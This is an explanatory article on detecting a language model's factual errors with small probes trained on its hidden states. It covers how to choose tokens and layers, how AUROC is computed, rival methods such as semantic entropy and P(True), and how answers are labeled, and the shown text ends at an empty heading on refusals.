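# Detecting a language model's errors with a probe on its own hidden states

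## What a probe on a language model's hidden states is

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a larger neural network computes while it runs. In error detection, the larger network is a language model that has answered a question, and the probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the answer is wrong. Researchers are interested in this method because language models write false answers in the same confident prose as true ones, so the text gives a reader little warning. To build the probe, they ask the model many questions, mark each answer right or wrong against a reference, record a vector of the model's internal numbers for each answer, and train the classifier on those examples.

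The *target model* is the model whose answers the probe checks. The *reader model* is the model whose hidden states the probe takes as input. In the basic method, they are the same model.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for the open Llama 3 models. The version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the version with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

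Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this, for token i at layer l, as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward network. The vector h(i, l) is the *hidden state* of token i at layer l. One run of a text through all the layers is a *forward pass*. At its end the model converts the last layer's hidden state at the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. The software picks a next token from those probabilities,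 appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produces 640 hidden states for a question and answer totaling 20 tokens, or about 2.6 million numbers. A probe that reads one token at one layer uses 4,096 of those numbers.

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so its hidden state depends only on those tokens. In the transformer design introduced by *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the model sets the attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before turning the scores into proportions, so later tokens receive no weight. Without this restriction, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Other transformers, called encoders, lack the restriction and compute the output at each position from the entire sequence (*Introduction to Transformers*, 2023).

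A hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, which limits the errors a probe can detect. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Connecticut?" twice and answers "Hartford" once and "New Haven" the other time. The hidden state at the question mark is the same both times, so a probe that reads it can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to detectors that read the end of the prompt. Only the final position has access to the whole question and answer.

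### The probe and the frozen model

The commonest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. According to *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026), a probe on a hidden state of d numbers has d + 1 parameters. So a probe on the smaller Llama 3 has 4,097 parameters, while the model itself has 8 billion.

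Training the probe adjusts only these few thousand numbers, and the language model stays unchanged, or "frozen". *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and a thermometer should not change the temperature it measures. If training also changed the language model, a good result would show that a model can learn to flag errors, but not whether its hidden states carried any sign of error beforehand. Freezing the model also avoids the risk that retraining it for one purpose will make it worse at others.

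Similar reasoning favours small probes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) argues that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a multilayer probe can compute the answer itself. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes a test by Hewitt and Liang, who compared probes' scores on the real task with their scores on randomized labels, which a probe can fit only by memorizing. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. Pimentel and colleagues, also cited in the review, argue instead that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds. This dispute hardly matters for catching wrong answers, but it matters a great deal for claims about what the model represents.

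A probe is trained separately from the model. Even if a simple probe accurately extracts a property from a hidden state, the model may not use that property to produce its output. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method.

### The model as its own feature extractor

The sentence "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven" is false, but nothing in its wording shows this. A classifier that worked from the words alone would need to have learned some geography to catch the error. A language model learns a great deal of geography in training and uses some of it when it processes the sentence. This makes the basic method attractive, because the probe judges an answer using a vector from the same network that produced it.

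Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, offer an explanation of why a model's hidden states might carry signs of an error the model has just made. They argue that to predict what follows a sentence, a model needs some internal record of whether the sentence is true. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to mention an old misconception, while text that follows the true version is more likely to discuss the other planets. A model also generates one token at a time, so it can start a sentence that has few true endings. In their trial, GPT-4 wrote "Pluto is the smallest" and went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is the second largest. If they are right, the sign of falsity can appear in the hidden state after the model has already written the words. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, and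 it does not show that the target model's own states are better for detecting its errors than another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute on that point. It calls a probe on the target model's own states a *self-probe* and one on a different model's states an *external probe*.

Researchers can apply a probe to the target model's *own answer*, which it generated, or to a *supplied answer*, which came from a person, a dataset or another model. The model processes both as strings of tokens, with no explicit marker to distinguish them.

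A self-probe requires access to the weights, or at least to software that runs the model and returns its intermediate values. Someone who can only send text to a commercial service gets back text, perhaps with some probabilities, but no hidden states. For this reason, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, could not compute their hidden-state comparison for GPT-4. Most published evidence therefore concerns open-weight models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters. The survey *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same general design, a transformer with backward-only attention, as standard for GPT, Gemini and Claude. It is therefore reasonable to expect some findings to carry over to those models, though outsiders can't easily check.

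### Errors, hallucinations and lies

An *error* here is an answer that disagrees with the reference answer. The *error label* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

"Hallucination" is a looser word. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, apply it to content that is coherent but factually inaccurate. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses it for "fluent but factually unsupported" text, which would include a lucky guess. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey that found 31 different frameworks for the term, and they count every kind of error as a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues single out *confabulations*, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer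 drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from a misconception learned from bad training data, which the model repeats every time.

In ordinary usage, a liar says something he believes is false in order to mislead. Calling a language model's false output a lie would therefore require evidence of what the model represents as true and what purpose the output serves. Error labels provide neither. The label is 1 whether a model says "New Haven" because of an unlucky random draw, because its training text repeated the mistake, or because a user instructed it to deceive. A true statement chosen to mislead is labeled 0. Azaria and Mitchell use "lying" in their title, but the labels behind their classifier mark statements only as true or false. A high score from a probe trained this way is a prediction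 of error, and the training data don't support calling it lie detection.

### AUROC

Most studies report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers the probe flags against the share of right answers it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one.

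If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they form nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The table shows in which pairs the wrong answer scores higher.

| | Right: 0.7 | Right: 0.2 | Right: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong: 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong: 0.3 | no | yes | yes |

Seven of nine gives an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a tie counts as half.

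AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can't do well by calling every answer correct. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, such a detector has 90 percent accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC ignores the scores' actual values, it doesn't measure whether they are meaningful as probabilities. Dividing all six scores above by ten leaves AUROC at 0.78, but a user who flags answers scoring above 0.5 would then catch none of the errors. Some papers code correct answers as 1; reversing both the labels and the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

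### Other ways of detecting errors

A probe has several rivals, and most of them need less access to the model.

The error-detection method that takes the least compute uses the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. A low average, or a single very low value, counts as a warning. But these probabilities also depend on wording. "Hartford" and "It's Hartford" mean the same thing and split the probability between them, and Azaria and Mitchell point out that a sentence's probability depends on its length and on how common its words are.

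One can also ask the model whether an answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called *P(True)*. A second prompt shows the model the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". A variant first lists several other answers sampled from the model for the same question. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model has more difficulty judging its own answers than supplied ones, perhaps because its own answers are close to the limit of what it would rate as plausible.

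*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement among repeated answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing (each must entail the other), and computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups. Suppose eight of ten answers are Hartford in various wordings and two are New Haven. The entropy, estimated from these counts, is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. Ten different cities would give 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 even if they are wrong, so the method misses an error that the model repeats consistently. It is also slow, since Farquhar and colleagues generate ten answers per question, while a linear probe adds one dot product to a forward pass.

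Finally, an outside judge is another language model or a search system that checks the answer against its own knowledge or against documents. It needs no access to the target model's internals, but it requires extra calls and can make mistakes.

### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces the idea to work in 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who studied image recognition. They fitted a linear classifier at successive depths of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the error in naming the pictured object fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the deepest block they list. No layer can add information about the picture that the input lacked, so the error fell because the layers put that information into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. They illustrate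 this with a photograph of a lion and the same image as raw computer code, from which a person could not recognize the lion quickly enough to escape.

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied correctness prediction in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Besides P(True), they trained a predictor called *P(IK)*, for "I know", which uses the last token of a question to estimate whether the model will answer it correctly. They labeled the questions by sampling 30 answers to each. P(IK) is not quite a probe in the sense used here, because its training adjusted the whole language model as well as the added classifier. After training on trivia questions alone, the largest version reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories. Adding examples from LAMBADA and other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA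 figure to 0.853.

They also raised a concern that persists in the field, that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for anyone and nothing specific to the model. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. P(IK) therefore has a model-specific component, but it was small in this test.

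A year later, Azaria and Mitchell went back to keeping the language model's weights frozen. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of models with about 7 billion parameters to predict whether a statement the model was processing was true or false. The statement could be one given to the model or one it had generated.

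## From question and answer to a vector

Suppose a user asks a chat model "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and it answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford." The model computes hundreds of hidden states for this exchange, and the basic probe uses one of them as input. Researchers have to decide what text to feed the model and which token and layer to take the hidden state from. These decisions can change AUROC by more than 0.1, even with the same model and the same answers.

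### One example, step by step

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template, in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. The software first puts the question between the markers for the user's turn, then adds the marker that opens the model's turn. The answer comes next, followed by a closing marker.

The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. If each word and punctuation mark in the example is one token, the question and the answer have seven tokens each. A template like Llama 3's adds about eleven more, for a total of about 25.

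All 25 tokens go through the model in one forward pass. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, so this produces 800 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, one per token and layer. Common software also returns the vectors that enter the first layer, so Singh (2026) recorded 33 vectors per position from a 32-layer Llama model in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*

Orgad and colleagues recorded the output of the feed-forward network (the term f in the formula for the hidden state) instead of the hidden state itself, after preliminary tests showed no significant difference between the two.

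When software runs many texts at once, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens until all have the same length. A script that takes the vector at the final position may then record the vector of a filler token. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore takes the vector at the last token that is not padding.

### Saving the states or feeding the text back in

Researchers can get these vectors in two ways. If the target model is writing the answer, they can save its hidden states during generation. They can also feed the prompt and finished answer back into the model as one text, which is the only option when the target model didn't write the answer. Singh uses this second method in a "teacher-forced" pass, in which the model processes existing tokens instead of choosing new ones.

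Both routes give the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences, because a hidden state depends only on the text up to its position, which is the same in both cases. This holds even with random sampling, which affects which token comes next but not what the layers compute from it. The only difference is at the last token the model picks, usually the closing marker. During generation, a token gets hidden states only when it becomes the input for the next step, so the last token never gets any. Feeding the text back in computes them.

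The match breaks if the tokens change. A model might generate "Hartford" as "Hart" and "ford", while the tokenizer, given the finished text, returns a single token. Saving the token numbers instead of the text avoids this. *Grounding Probes* has no such record, because its reader model checks responses that other models wrote. It tokenizes the prompt and the response separately and puts a space before the response, so that the boundary between them looks the same in training and in use. It also shortens texts of more than 4,096 tokens by cutting from the end. Since the response comes last, a very long source document can cause part of it to be cut.

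The hidden states also differ from those in the original run if the second run uses a different template. If a model answered under the instruction "Answer briefly" and the second run omits it, every later hidden state changes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores answers that the model might never have produced, so it places all the special markers in each text where they would be if the model had generated the answer.

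The template affects the answers as well as the vectors. In pilot runs, Singh gave three chat models plain text without the markers, and all three continued it as if it were a document. Labeling that output as wrong would have raised the error rate for reasons unrelated to the models' factual knowledge.

Finally, the two runs must use the same numerical precision, meaning the number of bits used to store each value. Loading a model in 16 bits for one run and 4 bits for the other shifts the hidden states, and an accidental mismatch in *Grounding Probes* lowered AUROC.

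For a working detector, using the same procedure in training and in use matters more than whether the two routes agree. A probe can learn from many formats, but its weights are fitted to the vectors of the format it was trained on.

### Asking the model to check the answer

The simplest input is the question followed by the answer, as in a real conversation. Researchers can also place both inside a verification prompt like the one for P(True). Gekhman and colleagues, for example, ask the model to reply A if the answer is correct and B if it is not. A probe can then read the hidden state at the end of this prompt, just before the model outputs a letter.

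A verification prompt could help because the model's next token then depends on whether the answer is correct. After a plain answer, the next token may be a full stop whether the answer is right or wrong. But the hidden state at the end of a verification prompt also contains whatever leads the model to print A or B, so a probe there might do little more than recover P(True). In preliminary experiments, Gekhman and colleagues found that probes performed about equally well with the two inputs, and they chose the plain one. They tested short factual questions on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the inputs could still differ on longer or harder tasks.

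Mrykhin and Malykh use training to find the additional prompt. They insert a few trainable vectors among the input token vectors and adjust them together with the probe's weights, while the model's weights stay fixed. The inserted vectors need not correspond to any words. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, and five inserted vectors add 20,480 more. They tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Their method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations of model size and question type. With the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.86.

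So what precedes an answer can affect how much a linear probe gets from the hidden states that follow. But the inserted vectors change those states, so the improved score of 0.86 doesn't measure what a linear probe could find when the model runs normally.

### The last prompt token and the last answer token

With a chat template, the last prompt token is the marker or line break just before the answer, not the question mark. A probe at this position can flag a likely error before the model starts answering, so the operator can avoid generating a bad answer. But it can't distinguish between two sampled answers to the same question, because the vector at this position is the same for both.

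Such a probe can still do well in a test, because many experiments use one answer per question. If the model tends to get obscure questions wrong and familiar ones right, a vector that reflects obscurity will separate many errors from correct answers, even if it contains no information about the answer. In eight of nine combinations, Mrykhin and Malykh got better results by reading before the answer with their inserted vectors than by reading after it with an ordinary linear probe.

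The last answer token is the obvious alternative, because its hidden state can draw on the whole question and answer. Some studies use the second-last token instead, since the last may be only a closing marker. The choice between these two tokens can make a large difference. When Orgad and colleagues tested the base version of Mistral 7B on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people, AUROC was 0.65 at the last token and 0.84 at the one before it.

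### The exact answer token

That result comes from a 2024 study in which Orgad and colleagues systematically compared positions. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and ten datasets that included trivia, arithmetic, pronouns, film roles and movie reviews. The models generated answers with no set length, always using the most probable next token. For each position, the researchers trained a logistic regression and picked the layer that worked best on validation data.

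They introduced the exact answer token. Changing this token would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. In the example, it is "Hartford". The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on three of the datasets.

| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, WinoBias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
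| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For the instruction-tuned Mistral, the average score over all ten datasets is 0.87 at the exact answer token and between 0.77 and 0.78 at each of the other three positions. On trivia, a probe on a hidden state computed from the question alone scored 0.76, higher than the 0.71 for a probe at the end of the finished answer. The hidden state at the end of the answer is computed from more text, but a linear classifier could evidently extract less from it.

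The exact answer token has little or no advantage in some cases. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, its advantage over the last token is only 0.02. For the base Mistral model on a test of logical inference, a probe at the end of the question scored 0.88, compared with 0.84 at the exact answer token.

Orgad and colleagues also tracked the signal across the whole text. AUROC was high just after the prompt, fell as the answer began, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again near the end, but less high. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

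When the exact answer has several tokens, the probe works better on the last one than on the first. This is plausible because after "New" in the answer "New Haven", the text could still continue with "London" or "York", and the hidden state can't encode a continuation that hasn't been selected yet. The probe worked about as well on the token just after the exact answer as on the answer's last token.

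### Finding the exact answer token

A detector needs a procedure to find the important word in a response, such as "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues use simple rules for questions with a small set of possible answers. For open questions, they first search the response for the reference answer. If it isn't there, they give the question and response to an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and prompt it to extract "only the relevant tokens", or to print "NO ANSWER" if the response doesn't answer the question. The prompt includes one worked example of each outcome. The software checks that the extracted words occur in the response and tries up to five times. Then it finds the tokens that match those words.

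In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models extracted exact answers from its own responses 95 to 99 percent of the time. The main experiments left out questions where extraction failed, so the AUROC figures apply to responses that contain a recognizable answer.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, object that this is circular, because finding the token requires the correct answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. The objection is only partly right, since the extraction prompt doesn't include the correct answer, and Orgad and colleagues say they searched for it first to save computation. But the method still requires running a second model. The experiment may also be flawed, because many right answers are located by searching for the correct answer, while wrong ones are located by a language model. If the two methods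 tend to mark slightly different tokens, a probe could use that difference to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues propose probing the last token of the first sentence, which a simple rule can find. They tested this on answers of at most 30 tokens from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B usually stopped after one sentence, but Llama 3.1 8B often continued until it hit the limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains", repeated itself and ran out of tokens mid-sentence, so its last token was "of". With probes at the last token of the answer, AUROC averaged 0.73 for Llama and 0.85 for Mistral over five question sets. Probing the end of the first sentence instead improved the results for both models, and much more for Llama.

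This rule assumes that the answer comes first. In their mathematics test, Mrykhin and Malykh prompt the model to solve the problem step by step and write the final answer at the end, so the first sentence would usually be the wrong place to probe. Models can also change their answer partway through. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama whether two film directors had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe at the end of the first sentence scores the "No", even if the user acts on the "yes".

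The problem mostly disappears when the answer is short. Gekhman and colleagues instruct their models to return the answer "with no text around it", so nearly every answer token is an exact answer token. Results from such experiments may not carry over to a chatbot that writes paragraphs.

### Averages and maximums

Instead of choosing one token, researchers can average the hidden states over the answer. This dilutes a difference that lies in only one or two tokens. Compare "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford." with "The capital of Connecticut is Stamford." If each has seven tokens, the first five hidden states are identical. The difference between the two averages is therefore

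(Δ6 + Δ7) / 7

where Δ6 and Δ7 are the differences at the city and at the full stop. The other five hidden states contribute nothing to the comparison between these answers, but they vary from question to question and so add noise.

The evidence on averaging depends on which tokens are averaged. In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, which uses texts of the form "Q: … A: …", the last token was better than the mean over the whole sequence in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.24. *Grounding Probes* recommends a mean, but only over the response. It leaves out the source passage because those tokens are the same whether or not the response is faithful to them. It also has a different task, which is to find claims unsupported by the source in summaries and other longer responses, where such claims can appear anywhere. Averaging seems more suitable for this task than for a one-word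 fact.

"Max pooling" refers to two procedures. In the first, the probe scores each token and the text gets the highest score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this on several concepts and models, using probes trained on the last token. In every case, max pooling did worse than scoring only the last token. The paper attributes the loss to the mismatch between training on one position and scoring all of them, so probes trained on every token might do better.

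The second procedure takes the largest value of each of the 4,096 numbers across the tokens and gives the resulting vector to the probe. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes it for the individual steps of a long solution. The rationale is that one strong value may be more informative than an average that includes many neutral tokens. Because the largest values can come from different tokens, the vector may not match the hidden state of any one token.

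### Which layer to read

The best layer usually lies between the middle and the end of the network. Orgad and colleagues found this across most of their datasets and models. Wang and colleagues found that an intermediate layer worked best, though which one varied with the model and the questions. When Mrykhin and Malykh took readings at the second-to-last token, the median best layer was 19 of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model, 25 of 36 in the middle one and 57 of 64 in the largest. The best layer also depended on the task, at 68 percent of the network's depth for trivia and 89 percent for medical questions.

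A fixed rule for choosing the layer can therefore miss the best one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe that scores every token and is placed by default at 95 percent of the model's depth. In a 36-layer model that is layer 34, nine layers above the median that Mrykhin and Malykh found for a model of that depth. Most researchers instead train a probe on every layer and compare the probes on data separate from the test set.

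A common explanation for the pattern is that layers do different work at different depths. In the first layers, the vector for "Hartford" mostly reflects the word itself, because attention has brought in little information from "capital" and "Connecticut". The last layers prepare the choice of the next token, such as a comma or a full stop, and information about the city may become harder for a linear classifier to extract. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea using the *intrinsic dimension*, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the arrangement of a set of vectors without losing much information.

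To estimate it, they take one vector per answer, all from the same layer, and measure the distance from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The ratio μ of the second distance to the first follows the density

p(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 for points along a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

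Across the layers, the intrinsic dimension tended to peak in the middle and again, often higher, near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the return of surface detail as the model prepares its next token. Their method chooses the layer at the first peak, skipping any peak after which the dimension soon climbs steadily to a higher value. This choice needs no error labels. On the five question sets, the chosen layers gave an average AUROC of 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral, compared with 0.725 and 0.846 when the layer was chosen by the probe's validation loss, which requires labels. The new rule had a clearer advantage on summaries, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.71 for Mistral. These results support the rule as a practical shortcut, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation of the peaks, since a peak could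 coincide with good probe performance for other reasons.

The choice matters more in some experiments than in others. One of the poorer selection rules that Wang and colleagues tried reduced Llama's average to 0.60. In Singh's data, by contrast, AUROC rose sharply in the first few layers and then stayed nearly level. When layers score that similarly, chance can determine which one ranks first. Mistral's best layer for Hindi questions at the last prompt token was layer 2, but the model correctly answered fewer than 1 percent of those questions, so the ranking depended on a handful of examples.

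A classifier can also use many layers at once. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) samples layers at even intervals through the whole depth of a model. For each layer, it takes the last token's hidden state and the mean hidden state over the sequence, and reduces them to summary statistics such as length, spread and the share of values near zero. A second network then processes these statistics in order of depth. This avoids having to choose a single layer, but the classifier is much larger than a linear probe, and a good score isn't evidence that any one hidden state separates right from wrong answers linearly.

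### Storage and computing time

In 16-bit precision, one hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. For 10,000 answers like the one about Hartford, saving one token at one layer takes 82 megabytes, while saving all 25 tokens at all 32 layers takes about 66 gigabytes. Researchers therefore usually choose a few positions first and save every layer only there. Singh uses 33 vectors at each of two positions, which take about 3 gigabytes for the 5,544 Llama responses.

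Comparing layers takes little time once the vectors are on disk. In Wang and colleagues' timings, training a small probe on each of Llama's 32 layers and computing its validation loss took about 30 seconds in total, although they call a full evaluation of every layer impractical. Their label-free rule took about 10 seconds.

When a probe is run on a response, the forward pass takes most of the time. In *Grounding Probes*, this pass averaged 60 milliseconds per response on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with a reader model of 3 billion parameters and 198 milliseconds with one of 14 billion, while applying the probe took less than half a millisecond. A self-probe doesn't need the additional pass if the hidden states are saved during generation. Using the exact answer token adds back some of the time, because a language model has to find that token.

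Mrykhin and Malykh's trainable vectors take little compute to apply but a lot to train. Each adjustment to the vectors changes the hidden states, so the software can't compute those states once and reuse them. Training took about 85 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on trivia, and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter version on mathematics problems.

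## Training data, labels and the classifier

A probe learns from hidden states paired with error labels. After choosing the token and layer, researchers still have to decide whose answers to use, how to label them and how to fit the classifier. The first two decisions matter most, because the classifier will use any difference that helps separate answers labeled correct from those labeled wrong, even if that difference is unrelated to truth.

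### Own answers and supplied answers

The direct approach is to ask the target model several thousand questions and label each answer as correct or incorrect. The training errors then resemble those the probe will have to detect in use. But someone has to label every answer, and a strong model may make few errors to train on. Researchers can avoid both problems by supplying the answers themselves. For example, they can take the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and replace the city, which gives them one true and one false example without any labeling by hand.

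A supplied error can be one the model would never make. "The capital of Connecticut is Osaka" is false but also very improbable, so a probe could separate it from the true sentence by how unexpected the last word is. Such a probe would be little help in detecting an error like "New Haven", which the model wrote because it was probable.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of training data. They used Llama 2 13B on three tasks in which the prompt contains the source material: summarizing a news article, continuing a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. They counted a claim as an error if the source didn't support it, even if the claim was true. The naturally occurring errors came from the model's own responses. For the synthetic errors in summaries,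 they used an existing set of summaries that people had edited to be wrong. For the other two tasks, they changed the source so that it no longer matched a response a person had written.

The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) and recall (the share of responses with errors that the probe flags). The last row shows the F1 from flagging responses at random, at the rate that gives the highest F1.

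| Training errors | Test errors | Summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random flagging | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on synthetic errors was almost perfect at detecting other synthetic errors but no better than random at detecting Llama's own errors. On conversations, it was only slightly better than random at detecting Llama's own errors. Its performance dropped less on summaries, even though the synthetic training set was the smaller of the two there. A high score on synthetic errors is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect the errors a model makes itself.

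### Marking the answers

String matching is the labeling method that takes the least work. It counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This can accept a wrong answer, such as "Not Hartford but New Haven" when the reference is "Hartford", or reject a right one, such as "JFK" when the reference is "John F. Kennedy".

Some researchers use a softer rule. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) scores short answers by the words they share with the reference and uses GPT-4 to compare longer answers with it. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) accepts an answer if it contains the reference or if it passes two thresholds, one for overlap in wording and one for similarity in meaning measured by a separate language model.

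Human annotators can judge answers that no rule covers, but they disagree. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark the smallest stretch of text that would need changing, and kept the words that at least two of them had marked. Agreement on whether a response contained any error, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.39 and 0.55. They also had another professional annotator judge the test responses. On summaries, this annotator's F1 against the majority labels was 0.55, and the probe's was 0.75. This doesn't show that the probe is better at finding errors, because it was trained on thousands of the original annotators' decisions and may have learned patterns specific to their labeling.

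A language model can also judge whether an answer is correct. Servedio and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the question, the reference and the answer, with three worked examples. Judging is easier than answering the question because the model only has to compare the answer with the reference.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, collected several imperfect signals of hallucination in answers that Llama 2 7B gave to questions about a passage. The first label is based on a reference answer. An answer passes if a string match with the reference succeeds or, failing that, if its sentence embedding, a vector that summarizes its meaning, has a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 with the reference's. For a second label, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B judges whether the passage supports the answer.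 The two labels often differed on answers that came close to the reference but went beyond the passage. The main experiments fitted the probes to the judge's labels alone, so they don't show whether combining the signals helps.

### Wrong labels

Random mistakes in the labels mostly hide how good a probe is. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.90, but a tenth of the answers marked wrong are right and a tenth of those marked right are wrong. In 81 percent of the pairs that AUROC compares, both labels are correct. In 1 percent both are mistaken, and in 18 percent the two answers really belong to the same class, so the order is a coin flip. The measured value is

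0.81 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.82

Systematic labeling mistakes are worse than random ones because the probe can learn them. If string matching marks correct answers as wrong when they are worded unusually, the probe can score higher by detecting unusual wording. Testing won't expose this if the test labels also come from string matching. It helps to train on the string-matching labels but have people check a sample of the test set.

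### Refusals

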